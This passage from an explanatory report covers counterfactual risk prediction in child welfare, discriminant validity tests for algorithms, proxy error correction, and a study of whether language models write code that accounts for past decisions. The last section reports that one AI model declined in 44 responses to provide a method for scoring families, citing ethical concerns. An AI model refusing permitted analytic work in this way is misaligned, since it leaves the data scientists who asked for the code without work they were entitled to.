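A model trained on the records could predict them perfectly, and it would rank group B as riskier. If the county followed this ranking and moved its investigators from A to B, new reports from group A would rise from 100 to 400. Even if help cut group B's reports by three quarters, as it had for group A, they would fall only from 200 to 50, and the total would rise from 300 to 450.

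Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, recommend training the model only on families that the agency did not investigate. This gives the right target if

E[*Y*(0) | *X*] = E[*Y*(0) | *X*, *T* = 0] = E[*Y* | *X*, *T* = 0]

The first step assumes that, among families with the same records, the decision to investigate was unrelated to the risk a family would face without an investigation. The second assumes that the recorded outcome for an uninvestigated family is the one it would have without an investigation, and that investigating one family doesn't affect another's outcome. The data must also include some uninvestigated families of every kind the model will score.

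Group A fails that last requirement. The agency helped every family in it, so no records show what happens to such families without help, and no calculation can recover the 40%.

Suppose instead that the agency left 100 of group A's families uninvestigated, and 40 of them had new reports. The 900 families it helped had 90 more, so group A's recorded rate is 13%, still below group B's. A model trained on the 100 uninvestigated families estimates 40% and ranks the groups correctly. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* describes a second method, inverse propensity weighting, which divides each uninvestigated family's outcome by the chance that the agency would not investigate such a family. That chance is one in ten here, so the 40 new reports count as 400 among 1,000 families, which again gives 40%.

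Both methods fail if screeners knew something important that the records omit. Perhaps they left the 100 families alone because the callers sounded calm, and only 15 of those families had new reports. Both methods would estimate group A's risk at 15% and again put it below group B's, and no one could detect this mistake from the data alone.

### What happened with real hotline calls?

Coston, Mishler and colleagues tried the correction on more than 30,000 calls to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Each call had over 1,000 features, covering the allegations, the worker's ratings of risk and danger, and the family's history in county records. To predict whether a new report would follow within six months, they trained one model on all the calls and a counterfactual model on only the screened-out calls.

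The ordinary model looked better when judged against the recorded outcomes, but the two models looked equally good when judged only on screened-out calls. The researchers preferred a third way of judging them, doubly robust estimation, which covers every call. It starts with a predicted risk for each family, then corrects the total using the prediction errors among uninvestigated families.

Suppose a model wrongly predicts a 30% risk for all 1,000 families in group A. It predicts 30 new reports among the 100 uninvestigated families, but there were 40. Each of these families represents ten in the group, so the 10 missing reports count as 100. Adding them to the predicted 300 gives 400, or the correct 40%. If the predictions are right but the estimated chances of investigation are wrong, there are no errors to weight, so the wrong weights don't affect the result. The method therefore works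 if either of its two models is right. It still assumes that the records contain everything relevant to both the decision and the outcome.

By this method, the counterfactual model ranked families better and was better calibrated, while the ordinary model underestimated risk. Nobody knows what would have happened to the investigated families, so the researchers also compared the scores with social workers' later decisions. Average risk should rise from families screened out, to those investigated, to those offered services, to those whose children went into foster care. The counterfactual model's scores followed this order, but the ordinary model rated the screened-out families as the riskiest.

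If the county had used the ordinary model to screen in half of all calls, roughly its existing rate, it would have screened in just over half of the cases that ended in foster care. With the counterfactual model, it would have screened in 73%. Neither model was designed to predict foster placement. On that outcome, the ordinary model had an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than chance, and the counterfactual model had an AUROC of 0.62.

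These comparisons are good evidence that ignoring past decisions can reverse a ranking in real data. They are weaker evidence that the counterfactual scores were right, because they depend on social workers being competent judges of risk. An AUROC of 0.62 is also modest. The researchers argue that the records capture most of what screeners use, but concede that nobody can test this. Later observations in the same county give some reason to doubt their claim. Screeners built causal stories from details of the allegations and used them to decide whether to rely on a score, according to a summary of research on such tools by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024).

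Decision dependency also distorts tests of fairness. Coston, Mishler and colleagues imagine a school where only boys attend tutoring, because it clashes with girls' sports practice, and every tutored student passes. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will seem to raise false alarms about boys, because the tutored boys passed. If the school adjusted the model to remove these apparent errors, it would withdraw tutoring from boys who need it. In the Allegheny data, the counterfactual model looked poorly calibrated by race when judged by recorded outcomes, because Black families were more likely to be investigated, which lowered their risk. Under the doubly robust test, it was well calibrated for both Black and White families.

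### The dispute over the Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The county uses a different model from those in that experiment. Its screeners have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives most reports a score from 1 to 20, since August 2016. The tool covers reports that the county may legally dismiss without investigating. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, scores of 18 to 20 lead to an investigation by default if the household includes a child under 16. Scores of 1 to 12 lead to no investigation by default if every child is at least seven. Supervisors regularly override both defaults.

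The first version of the tool predicted both new reports and removal from home. Later versions stopped predicting new reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The tool now predicts whether a judge will order a child's removal within two years.

Each target has a different weakness. The records show whether each family was reported again, even if screeners didn't investigate, which is why Coston, Mishler and colleagues could use new reports as a target. But people report families that have done no harm, and much harm goes unreported. Removal of a child from home is closer to serious danger, but it can't happen unless somebody investigates. The records therefore can't show the risk to a child if nobody investigates, which is what screeners need to know.

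Removal is a partly defensible target if the screener wants to know what an investigation would find, because an investigation is partly a test for danger and removal indicates the result. But it misses cases in which the investigation helps the family stay together. Suppose investigators find a neglected child and arrange services that work so well that the child stays at home. The records will count the case as a negative, and a model trained on removals will learn to give low scores to families like this one, although investigating them did a lot of good.

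The main evidence for removal as a target comes from a study of hospital records by Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the team that built the tool, and colleagues. According to Coston and colleagues, the study found that children with high scores at the time of a report were more likely to go to an emergency department or hospital with an injury afterwards, and concluded that foster placement was "a reasonable proxy for child harm". This is a sound kind of test, because hospital visits don't depend directly on the decisions of judges and caseworkers. But many injuries are accidents, and poverty could raise both the risk of injury and the risk of removal. The higher injury rate shows that the score is related to harm, but not that it is equally accurate for poor and better-off families, or that it detects neglect that causes no injury.

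Critics object that the tool learns from a system that has treated some families unfairly. *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) cites research and reporting which found that the tool worsened bias against Black and disabled people. The county draws the opposite conclusion about race in its summary. In one study it cites, the gap between investigation rates for Black and White children in the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points after the tool was introduced. Two of the study's three authors had helped build the tool. A Stanford team that the county hired also found narrower racial gaps, as did a randomized trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado.

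Both sides could be right, because they may be comparing different things. A tool can give Black families higher scores on average and still narrow the racial gap in screeners' decisions, if that gap was wider without the tool. Neither result shows whether the scores match the danger children are in.

The county also argues that its earlier practice was worse. Before the tool, screeners investigated almost half of the cases that the tool scores as lowest-risk and dismissed a quarter of those it scores as highest-risk. These figures measure how much screeners disagreed with the tool, not how often they were wrong. A comparison from California instead measured how many children later entered foster care. Of the 7% of children whom an algorithm rated most at risk, 74.9% did, against 50.3% of an equally large group that a manual checklist picked. The algorithm clearly predicted placement better.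 Whether it also predicted harm better depends on whether placement is a valid proxy for harm, which is disputed.

How much a flawed target matters depends partly on whether staff follow the score. During the tool's first year, a fault caused some scores to be displayed incorrectly, and screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle. They seldom changed a decision to match a score, which limits both the harm from bad scores and the benefit from accurate ones.

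The tool was still in use in October 2026. Allegheny County's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". The county's 2024 summary describes it as the likelihood of court-ordered removal. As with the COMPAS guide, readers of the page could mistake the proxy, removal, for harm itself. The county has begun to address decision dependency more directly in its separate tool for prioritizing housing. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) lists inverse propensity weighting in the details of its January update.

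### What would you ask an oracle?

Coston and colleagues sketch a five-part set of questions that an agency could answer before building or buying a model. The agency describes the decision, examines construct, internal and external validity, and then weighs any weaknesses against the expected benefits, such as saving screeners' time.

The most useful question is in the second part, where respondents imagine an oracle that can answer any question about the future and write down what they would ask it. In the hotline example, they would ask whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. They then list the outcomes in their data, explain how each differs from the oracle's answer, and say for which groups the difference is likely to be largest. One such outcome is a new report, and the sample response notes that families of colour and poorer families are more likely to receive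 one whatever the true risk. Further questions cover whether the agency sees the outcome after every decision and whether the decision changes the outcome.

The paper's sample question to the oracle is incomplete because it doesn't specify whether the agency investigates. An oracle that foresees a successful investigation would truthfully answer that the child will come to no harm, and a screener who relied on that answer might dismiss the report. The agency should ask what will happen if nobody investigates. The paper's later questions about decisions should lead a careful team to notice this, but the omission is notable because the paper otherwise explains the problem so clearly.

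The external validity questions cover where and when the data come from, which cases are missing, and how the people the model will score may differ from those in the data. Coston and colleagues expect developers, managers, frontline staff and community members to take part. They suggest publishing the answers or sending them to an independent board, like those that review human subjects research. They present all this as an outline and did not test it.

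### How researchers built the Situate AI Guidebook

The same five researchers developed the idea into the Situate AI Guidebook, a larger set of questions for public agencies. Between November 2022 and June 2023, Kawakami and colleagues worked with 32 people in the United States: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and eleven community advocates. They approached 19 agencies, and four took part.

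In each session, participants chose a scenario, such as deciding whether to develop a proposed algorithm, and suggested questions that an agency should discuss. They saw other people's questions only afterward, so that these wouldn't limit their own ideas. The researchers merged and reworded the suggestions between sessions, and participants in later sessions reviewed the growing list and a proposed process for using it.

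The result has 132 questions: 52 on goals and intended use, 38 on society and law, 18 on data and modelling, and 24 on governance. For one question, participants imagine that the tool perfectly improves its target outcome and describe what problems this might create elsewhere. Another question is whether a term in the data, such as "reunification", has changed meaning over time.

An agency appoints a facilitator, who picks the topics and the people to invite. The group discusses only some of the 132 questions, since one meeting is too short to cover them all. The facilitator then writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, the main counter-arguments and any work still to do. The agency publishes the report and invites comments. The researchers first planned to require consensus, but dropped this after participants called it impractical and unnecessary.

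Leaders asked one participant's team for an algorithm to help decide whom to investigate for fraud. The team tried to "get them away from this" because the algorithm would have produced many false positives and investigations are highly intrusive. An early meeting with frontline staff and analysts might have stopped the idea sooner.

So far, the evidence for the guidebook consists of participants' views on whether its questions were clear and important. No agency had yet used the questions to make a real decision, and Kawakami and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well the guidebook works in practice. The agencies planned to try it, but in December 2025 the project's web page still offered version 1 as a work in progress. A proper test would have to compare projects that agencies approved with and without the guidebook, to see whether those approved with it failed less often.

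The guidebook covers far more than validity, but none of the sample questions in the paper's main text are about whether past decisions changed the outcomes in the data. A group could discuss fairness and community needs thoughtfully and still approve a model that ranks families in the wrong order. The earlier protocol is narrower, but a group using it would be more likely to catch that mistake.

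### Can deliberation make a bad system look acceptable?

Some people think agencies should refuse to use algorithms for certain decisions, however well the algorithms predict. For them, the risk of a deliberation process is that an agency could decide to use an algorithm first, then hold meetings and publish a report, and cite both when people object.

Advocates of deliberation count legitimacy among its benefits. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for policymakers, recommends keeping documents such as a log of arguments, partly because they "provide transparency and legitimacy to the process". The research institute Data & Society (2023) notes that public participation adds legitimacy but can also lead to the rejection of projects that a community doesn't support. A process deserves this legitimacy only if it could really have led to a project's rejection.

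Allegheny County says that its tool followed years of community engagement, validation, ethical review and independent evaluation. Yet when researchers held discussion groups with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others, the responses were mostly negative. The county's Department of Human Services replied that the concerns "did not appear justified", noting that participants hadn't seen the evidence on racial gaps. That evidence is relevant to the charge of racism, but not to the objections that such tools widen the surveillance of families or that the money would do more good if the families received it.

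Coston and colleagues anticipate part of the objection. They place their work in the tradition of refusing technology, and criticize checklists that assume a system will go ahead once developers complete every step. They designed their protocol to question whether an algorithm is appropriate at all, and they stress that completing it is not enough to justify using one. The guidebook also begins with the question of whether to proceed. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, which Coston co-wrote, repeats that a valid model may still be wrong to deploy because of concerns about surveillance and institutional power.

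This reply shows that the researchers intend refusal to be possible, but nobody in the process has the power to refuse. The agency appoints the facilitator, chooses the questions and can go ahead over recorded objections. The current guidebook is for agency staff and isn't designed to support discussions with affected families. One community advocate told Kawakami and colleagues that agencies often invite people in and then never follow up. The researchers suggest outside bodies may need to give agencies reasons to use the guidebook responsibly.

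Staff who see a problem may also need support. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), a study of AI ethics toolkits, recommends that toolkits help practitioners make their case to leaders and treat ethics as a matter for collective action. Some frontline workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they would rather first agree on their concerns among themselves than raise them alone in front of managers.

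An agency could make it more credible that it would refuse to use a tool by writing down in advance which findings would end the project. For a child welfare hotline tool, it might agree to stop if the records contain no uninvestigated families of the kind it most wants to find, or if the target is unrelated to injuries and other independent signs of harm. It could also let an outside board, including people who have been through the child welfare system, decide whether those conditions apply. People who oppose any scoring of families would still object, but they could see that the agency had been willing to stop.

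## Can a statistical test show that an algorithm predicts the wrong thing?

In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Amanda Coston proposes a test for discriminant validity, the requirement that a measure hasn't accidentally captured some other construct. Developers can run the test without a record of the quantity they really want to predict. They name one or more permissible proxies, such as grades or later employment, and an impermissible proxy, such as race, gender or a different illness. The model passes if it predicts the permissible proxies better than the impermissible one.

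### Three models that learned something unwanted

In the 1970s a staff member at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to choose which applicants to interview. He studied how his colleagues graded applicants and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's grades. By 1982 the program made all the initial selections. *A Blot on the Profession*, a BMJ editorial reprinted by the AI Incident Database, reports that the program inferred race from surnames and birthplaces, and gave women and applicants from racial minorities a lower chance of an interview. The program added no new bias, since it copied the panel faithfully. As many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race.

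Amazon began building models in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported that the models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon neutralized those terms but couldn't be sure the models wouldn't penalize others, and it disbanded the team by early 2017. The models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

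The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag possible fraud when people ask for an advance on their first Universal Credit payment. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish. Coston writes that DWP's proxy was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, so someone who misread a question counted the same as someone who lied. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* instead describes the training data as past claims and fraud referrals, but it also reports that the model flags fraud and error together. A caseworker reviews each flagged claim.

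Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that DWP's internal analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, though the department had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". Disparities alone can't show whether honest mistakes caused them. But DWP's later fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, counts 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, so even a small disparity could affect many people.

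### What does it mean to predict one outcome better than another?

A loss is a penalty for a bad prediction. Coston mostly uses log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If a model gives an applicant an 80% chance of good grades, the loss is 0.22 if the grades are good and 1.61 if they aren't. The expected loss, written E[*L*], is the average loss over everyone the model might score.

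With *M* permissible proxies, the model has what Coston calls loss discriminance if

E[*L* for the impermissible proxy] > E[*L* for permissible proxy *j*], for every *j* from 1 to *M*

If a model's expected losses are 0.55 for grades, 0.51 for employment and 0.69 for gender, the condition holds. If the loss for employment were 0.72 instead, the condition would fail, even though the model would still predict grades better than gender.

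The condition is relative because race and academic success may be correlated, so even a valid model may predict race to some extent. Coston objects only when the model predicts race at least as well as it predicts success.

A model trained on grades produces only one number per person, the chance of good grades, which can't be read as the chance of being White. If 93% of applicants are White, a score of 50% is a very poor estimate of that chance, even if high and low scores separate the groups almost perfectly. Coston therefore uses Platt scaling, which fits a separate logistic regression for each outcome on people set aside for this purpose. The regression for race might convert a score of 40% to an 85% chance of being White and a score of 60% to a 98% chance. The losses then reflect how well the score can be used to predict race.

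### The test, step by step

The procedure for several permissible proxies is as follows:

1. Recalibrate the model's score for each outcome on the set-aside data.
2. For each person in a separate evaluation set, calculate the loss for every outcome.
3. Rank each person's losses from smallest to largest, and average the ranks of the impermissible proxy.
4. Shuffle the losses among the outcomes within each person many times, and count how often the average rank comes out at least as high as the real one. This share is the p-value.

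Take three invented applicants, with grades and employment as the permissible proxies.

| Applicant | Loss for grades | Loss for employment | Loss for gender | Rank of gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 3 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 3 |

Gender has an average rank of 3. If the three outcomes were interchangeable, its average rank would tend towards 2. Gender would have the largest loss for all three applicants in about one of every 27 shuffles (1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3), or 3.7% of the time. That is below the usual 5% limit, so the model passes.

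When there is only one permissible proxy, Coston subtracts its loss from the loss for the impermissible proxy and applies the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. Analysts who test several models or impermissible proxies are more likely to see a pass by chance, so they apply Holm's correction. With four tests, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.05/4, the next no more than 0.05/3, and so on until one fails.

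The ranking version doesn't quite match the definition, which requires the model to predict every permissible proxy better than it predicts gender. Suppose there are three permissible proxies, and for every applicant the model predicts two of them better than gender and one worse. Gender then ranks third out of four each time. The average rank expected by chance is 2.5, so with a few dozen applicants the model would pass the test without meeting the definition. Analysts could avoid this by running the single-proxy test against each permissible proxy and requiring the model to pass every time.

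### Law school admissions: a pass for gender, no pass for race

Coston tried the test on records from the US Law School Admission Council. A logistic regression used applicants' admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year law school grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. She also trained two models with an adversary, a separate model trained to predict race or gender from the main model's internal representation while the main model is trained to prevent this.

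The ordinary model passed the test for gender, with a p-value close to 0. Of the four outcomes, gender had the largest loss for 45.7% of applicants and the smallest for only 2.4%. The p-value for race was close to 1, because race had the smallest loss for 91% of applicants. The model trained to hide gender also passed the test for gender, but the model trained to hide race didn't pass the test for race.

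The AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing, gives another view of the same models.

| Outcome | Ordinary model | Model trained to hide race |
|---|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Overall grades | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Bar exam | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Race | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The ordinary model separates White from non-White applicants far better than it separates strong students from weak ones, although race is not one of its inputs. Some non-White applicants are missing from this version of the data, so the exact size of the difference may not hold for all applicants.

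### Did race fail because most applicants were White?

Coston recalibrates partly to keep differences in how common the outcomes are from determining the result. Without recalibration, both the ordinary model and the one trained to hide race would have passed the test for race. But recalibration removes only part of the effect of these differences, because a very rare or very common outcome is easy to predict with a low loss even if the score is useless.

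Suppose someone replaces the model's scores with random numbers. After recalibration, everyone has about a 93% predicted chance of being White and a 50% predicted chance of having above-median grades. The average log loss is 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, so random numbers seem to predict race much better than grades.

Coston's appendix contains a similar case. The impermissible proxy was membership of the highest income category, which covers about 8% of applicants. The model could barely predict it, with an AUROC of 0.54, yet the p-value was again close to 1. For 92% of applicants, the loss for income was lower than the loss for grades. That is also the share of applicants outside the category, and a model that gave everyone an 8% chance of being in it would get much the same result.

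The model's failure on the test for race is therefore weak evidence that it predicts race instead of success. The AUROC of 0.89 is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how many applicants are White. Training the model to hide race cut the AUROC to 0.64, a large change that the test did not detect, as the p-value stayed close to 1. The pass for gender is more convincing, because gender and above-median grades are both fairly evenly split. Analysts could fix the test by measuring how much lower each loss is with the score than with a base-rate guess, and comparing those reductions.

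### COMPAS and the limits of the method

Coston also tested the COMPAS scores from Broward County. Earlier research had found that simple models using only age and past offences predict rearrest about as well as more complex ones, so she asked whether the scores capture any risk beyond that associated with being young. She used rearrest within two years as the permissible proxy, only to illustrate the method. The impermissible proxies were being under 25 and being Black.

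The scores did not pass the test for either age or race. For age, the p-value was close to 1. For race, it was 0.0255, just above the limit of 0.025 that Holm's correction sets for the smaller of two p-values. However, an appendix table lists race as a pass, with a p-value close to 0. A result this close to the limit shouldn't be treated as conclusive about COMPAS.

The scores predicted who was young or Black nearly as well as who would be rearrested, with AUROCs of 0.69 for age, 0.68 for race and 0.70 for rearrest. But the failure for age has the same weakness as the law school result. Only a third of the people with the highest scores were under 25, so young people must have been a minority in the data, which makes a low loss easier to reach.

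Even if the scores had clearly passed the test for race, this would have shown only that they predict arrests better than they predict race. It would not have shown that arrests are a good proxy for crime. The data also cover only people who had the opportunity to reoffend, whereas courts score everyone, including people they later detain.

### What do a pass and a failure prove?

A failure is inconclusive, because Coston designed the test to make a false pass unlikely and accepted that some valid models will fail. If the evaluation had included only applicants A and B, gender would still have ranked last every time, but the p-value would have been 1/9, or 11%, and the model would have failed for lack of data. She recommends collecting more data first. If the model still fails, developers should re-examine the target and whether the task suits prediction. They shouldn't keep adjusting the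 model until it passes, because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely.

Whether an algorithm passes the test depends heavily on which permissible proxy is chosen. At St George's, the obvious choice would have been the selection panel's grades. The program matched those closely and would almost certainly have predicted them better than it predicted applicants' sex or race. It would have passed even though up to 60 people a year lost interviews because of it. To catch the problem, the school would have needed a record that didn't depend on the panel, such as later exam results, and it had those only for students it had admitted.

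For the benefits model, DWP could treat proven fraud as the permissible proxy and honest mistakes as the impermissible one, if caseworkers recorded them separately. Suppose 1% of claims are fraudulent and 10% contain honest mistakes. Random scores would then have an average loss of 0.06 for fraud and 0.33 for mistakes, so they would pass the test. Unequal base rates can therefore produce the false passes that Coston set out to prevent, as well as unwarranted failures.

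### Modelling the error instead

Another approach is to describe how the proxy differs from the target and correct for the difference. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, point out that every prediction system contains a measurement model, even if that model is only the unstated assumption that the proxy and the target are the same. Of 72 experiments on how people make decisions with algorithms, 66 relied on that assumption.

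A proxy may produce false positives and false negatives equally often, or it may produce more false negatives. Its errors may also depend on who the person is, as when health care costs understate Black patients' needs. Past decisions can also change the outcome being predicted (decision dependency) or determine whose outcomes are recorded (selective labels).

Among other checks, Guerdan and colleagues recommend outcome cross-validation, which is similar to Coston's test. Developers train a model on one proxy and see how well it predicts other reasonable proxies. Obermeyer and colleagues did this when they checked how well a model trained to predict cost predicted chronic illness. The method needs no error rates, but like other comparisons between proxies, it can't reveal a flaw that the proxies share.

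The companion paper turns the measurement model into a correction. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, assume that for people with the same features

recorded rate = (1 − *m*) × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

where *m* is the share of true cases the proxy misses and *f* is the share of other people it wrongly counts. If *m* is 20%, *f* is 10% and the records show a rate of 31%, the true rate is (0.31 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.10), or 30%.

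They let *m* and *f* depend on the decision, because a decision can change how well a proxy works. Using the artificial version of Obermeyer and colleagues' hospital data, they counted patients above the 55th percentile as having high costs or high need. Among patients without high need, 37% of those outside the care programme had high costs, compared with 64% of those enrolled, perhaps because closer supervision leads to more spending. But only 452 of the 48,784 patients were enrolled, and the hospital didn't choose them at random.

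The method estimates risk separately for each decision. It changes the loss function so that training on the faulty labels gives, on average, the same result as training on the true ones. It also reweights people to correct for how past decision-makers chose them. This addresses decision dependency as well as measurement error.

### Where do the error rates come from?

Researchers can't count the proxy's errors directly because they don't observe the target. Guerdan and colleagues rely on "anchors", points where outside knowledge supplies the true rate. Among patients who certainly don't have a disease, the share recorded as having it equals the proxy's false positive rate, *f*. Among patients who certainly have it, that share equals 1 − *m*, where *m* is the false negative rate. A known average for the whole population can replace either anchor.

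The correction will be wrong if the anchor is wrong. In the example, suppose an analyst assumes that the highest-risk patients are certain to have the disease, when their true risk is 85%. Their recorded rate is 69.5%, so the analyst concludes that the proxy misses 30.5% of cases instead of 20%. The corrected rate for the earlier group is then 35% instead of 30%.

Guerdan and colleagues encountered this problem in data from a lottery for public health insurance in Oregon, to which they had added known errors. No one's estimated risk of a new chronic condition exceeded about 85%, so the assumption that somebody was certain to develop one was false, and corrections that used it performed poorly. Corrections based on the population average and on people with almost no risk did well. They could check these assumptions only because they had the true outcomes, which a developer who needs the correction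 wouldn't have.

They also ran simulations in which the anchors were exactly right. In one, the proxy missed 30% of true cases and wrongly counted 10% of the others as cases.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ignores both measurement error and past decisions | 53% |
| Uses true outcomes but ignores past decisions | 61% |
| Accounts for past decisions but not measurement error | 68% |
| Corrects both, with estimated error rates | 66% |
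| Corrects both, with known error rates | 73% |
| Learns directly from the outcomes it needs to predict | 77% |

Correcting both problems helped most when the researchers supplied the true error rates. When they estimated the rates instead, correcting both did slightly worse than a simpler method that ignored measurement error. Across the five combinations of error rates they tried, it did better than the simpler method in three and worse in two.

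The correction produces an adjusted risk for each person, which a screener or doctor could use, whereas Coston's test yields only a pass or an inconclusive result. But the correction needs much stronger assumptions. The records must contain everything relevant that influenced past decisions, and the error rates must not vary with people's features. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption can be unreasonable, including in the hospital study. Coston's test requires only that the permissible proxies reflect the target better than the impermissible one does.

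### Checking a proxy before correcting it

*proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source package, released by Meta in 2026, that combines diagnosis and correction for outcomes that take too long or cost too much to measure for everyone. It checks whether the people with known outcomes resemble the whole population, whether the proxy matches the outcome for individuals, whether the proxy and the outcome lead to the same overall estimate, and whether the relationship between them holds in other times and places.

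The package then matches each fault to a remedy, such as reweighting an unrepresentative sample or recalibrating probabilities that are too high. If a proxy ranks people badly, Darmon and colleagues advise replacing it or retraining the model behind it, because no later adjustment will help. They also prove that one common correction makes estimates less accurate if the proxy was already adequate, so there is good reason to diagnose a proxy before correcting it. In two of the six uses at Meta that they describe, the team rejected every candidate proxy.

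The package needs some cases in which the real outcome is known. Meta can pay reviewers to decide whether each post in a sample is a scam. DWP could ask caseworkers to investigate a random sample of advances and judge whether each error was deliberate, although those judgments would contain mistakes. Courts have no comparable way to find out which defendants committed crimes that the police never discovered.

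## Can language models be relied on to formulate the problem?

Data scientists increasingly ask large language models to write their prediction code. If a request leaves the target vague, the model has to choose one, which makes it responsible for part of the problem formulation. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (November 2026), Jennifer Zhang and Amanda Coston tested how well models do this.

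They looked for one error, ignoring decision dependency and training on outcomes that past decisions have changed. They chose it because, under suitable assumptions, it has a definite remedy that an assessor can look for in the code. It is much harder to mark an answer right or wrong on whether healthcare cost is an acceptable proxy for need.

### Three settings and seven prompts

Zhang and Coston wrote requests for three settings in which the people using the predictions need to know what would happen without an intervention.

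| Setting | Past decision | Recorded outcome | Intended target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | Whether to investigate a report | New report within six months | Risk of a new report without an investigation |
| Healthcare | Whether to enrol a patient in a care programme | Healthcare cost | Expected cost without the programme |
| Employment | Whether to enrol a person in job training | Later earnings | Expected earnings without training |

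The child welfare records were simulated. The healthcare records came from the artificial dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, and the employment records came from a real US job-training programme and a comparison group. Zhang and Coston renamed columns and slightly altered numbers in the healthcare and employment records so that models would be less likely to recognize them.

Each request for Python code described the task, listed the columns and showed ten sample rows. The child welfare request was for a model of new reports that would help find high-risk children and "inform future screening decisions". According to its list of columns, investigated families had been referred to services such as counselling and home visits.

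The seven prompts differed only in the hint at the end. The first had no hint. The second, third and fourth described the decision in ordinary language, with the target left implicit in the second and spelled out most fully in the fourth. The fifth gave the target as a formula, along with the assumption needed to estimate it. The sixth included an instruction to train only on cases without the intervention and the reason for it. The seventh combined the hints from the fifth and sixth.

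Zhang and Coston tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. They sent every prompt to every model 30 times for each of four datasets (the child welfare data came in two versions), which produced 9,240 responses. The results below use the simpler child welfare version.

They accepted code that trained only on people who had not received the intervention. They also accepted code that trained on everyone, with the past decision as a feature, and then set that feature to "no intervention" when making predictions. The third method they accepted was inverse propensity weighting. They read the code but didn't run it.

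### What happened without a hint?

| Setting | Correct code, August models | Correct code, September models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0 of 169 | 34 of 150 |
| Healthcare | 0 of 180 | 3 of 150 |
| Employment | 36 of 180 | 117 of 150 |

The August total for child welfare is 169 because it excludes 11 responses that contained no method for scoring individual children. Across all the prompts and both versions of the data, the August models declined to provide a method in 44 responses, citing concerns about ranking families. All but one of these responses came from GPT-5.6 Sol. People who oppose scoring families at all might consider them the best responses in the study, but Zhang and Coston left them out of the rates.

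The averages combine very different results from individual models. Claude Opus 5.5 produced 24 of the 34 correct child welfare responses, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced none. In the August employment results, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 29 of the 36. A developer therefore can't infer much about a particular model from the average, or about its performance in one setting from its performance in another.

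Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best on employment because researchers who study cause and effect have written so much about this job-training data. If they are right, the employment figures overstate how well the models would do for an agency whose records nobody has written about. The disguise was also imperfect, since 276 of the September models' 1,050 healthcare responses mentioned a name connected with the source, such as Obermeyer.

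The error probably matters least in the healthcare case, even though that result is the worst in the table. Only about 0.9% of patients were in the care programme, so leaving them out would barely change the training data. It could still matter for the kinds of patients the hospital enrolled most often. In the simulated child welfare data, about half of the reports led to an investigation, and the average risk of a new report was 30% without an investigation and 10% with one. If screeners had picked half the families at random, the recorded rate would be 20%, well below the 30% that screeners need to know.

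### A plain description helped, but it gave a lot away

When given one of the three plain-language hints, the September models wrote correct code in 1,345 of 1,350 responses. Even the hint that left the target implicit led to correct code in 448 of 450 responses. The August models were much less consistent. With that same hint, three of them were right in 89 of 90 child welfare responses and the other three in 2 of 90, for an average of 51%.

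Zhang and Coston conclude that, for the newer models and these datasets, describing the practical setting appears to be enough. But their description also gives part of the answer, and only someone who had already noticed the problem could have written it. They write that "screening may have protective effects" and that outcomes may therefore differ between families the county investigated and families it didn't. They add that the code may use the screening decision for training, but that the finished model can't use it as an input because screeners will see the score before they decide.

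All three plain-language hints contain these sentences, so the experiment can't show which sentence made the difference. It would have been useful to test a hint that explained only when screeners would see the score. The results show that the newer models could reliably solve the problem once somebody had pointed it out, but were much less reliable at noticing that it needed solving.

When technical instructions in the prompt supplied the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99–100% of the August models' code was correct, as was all of the September models' code.

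### Warnings in the text, errors in the code

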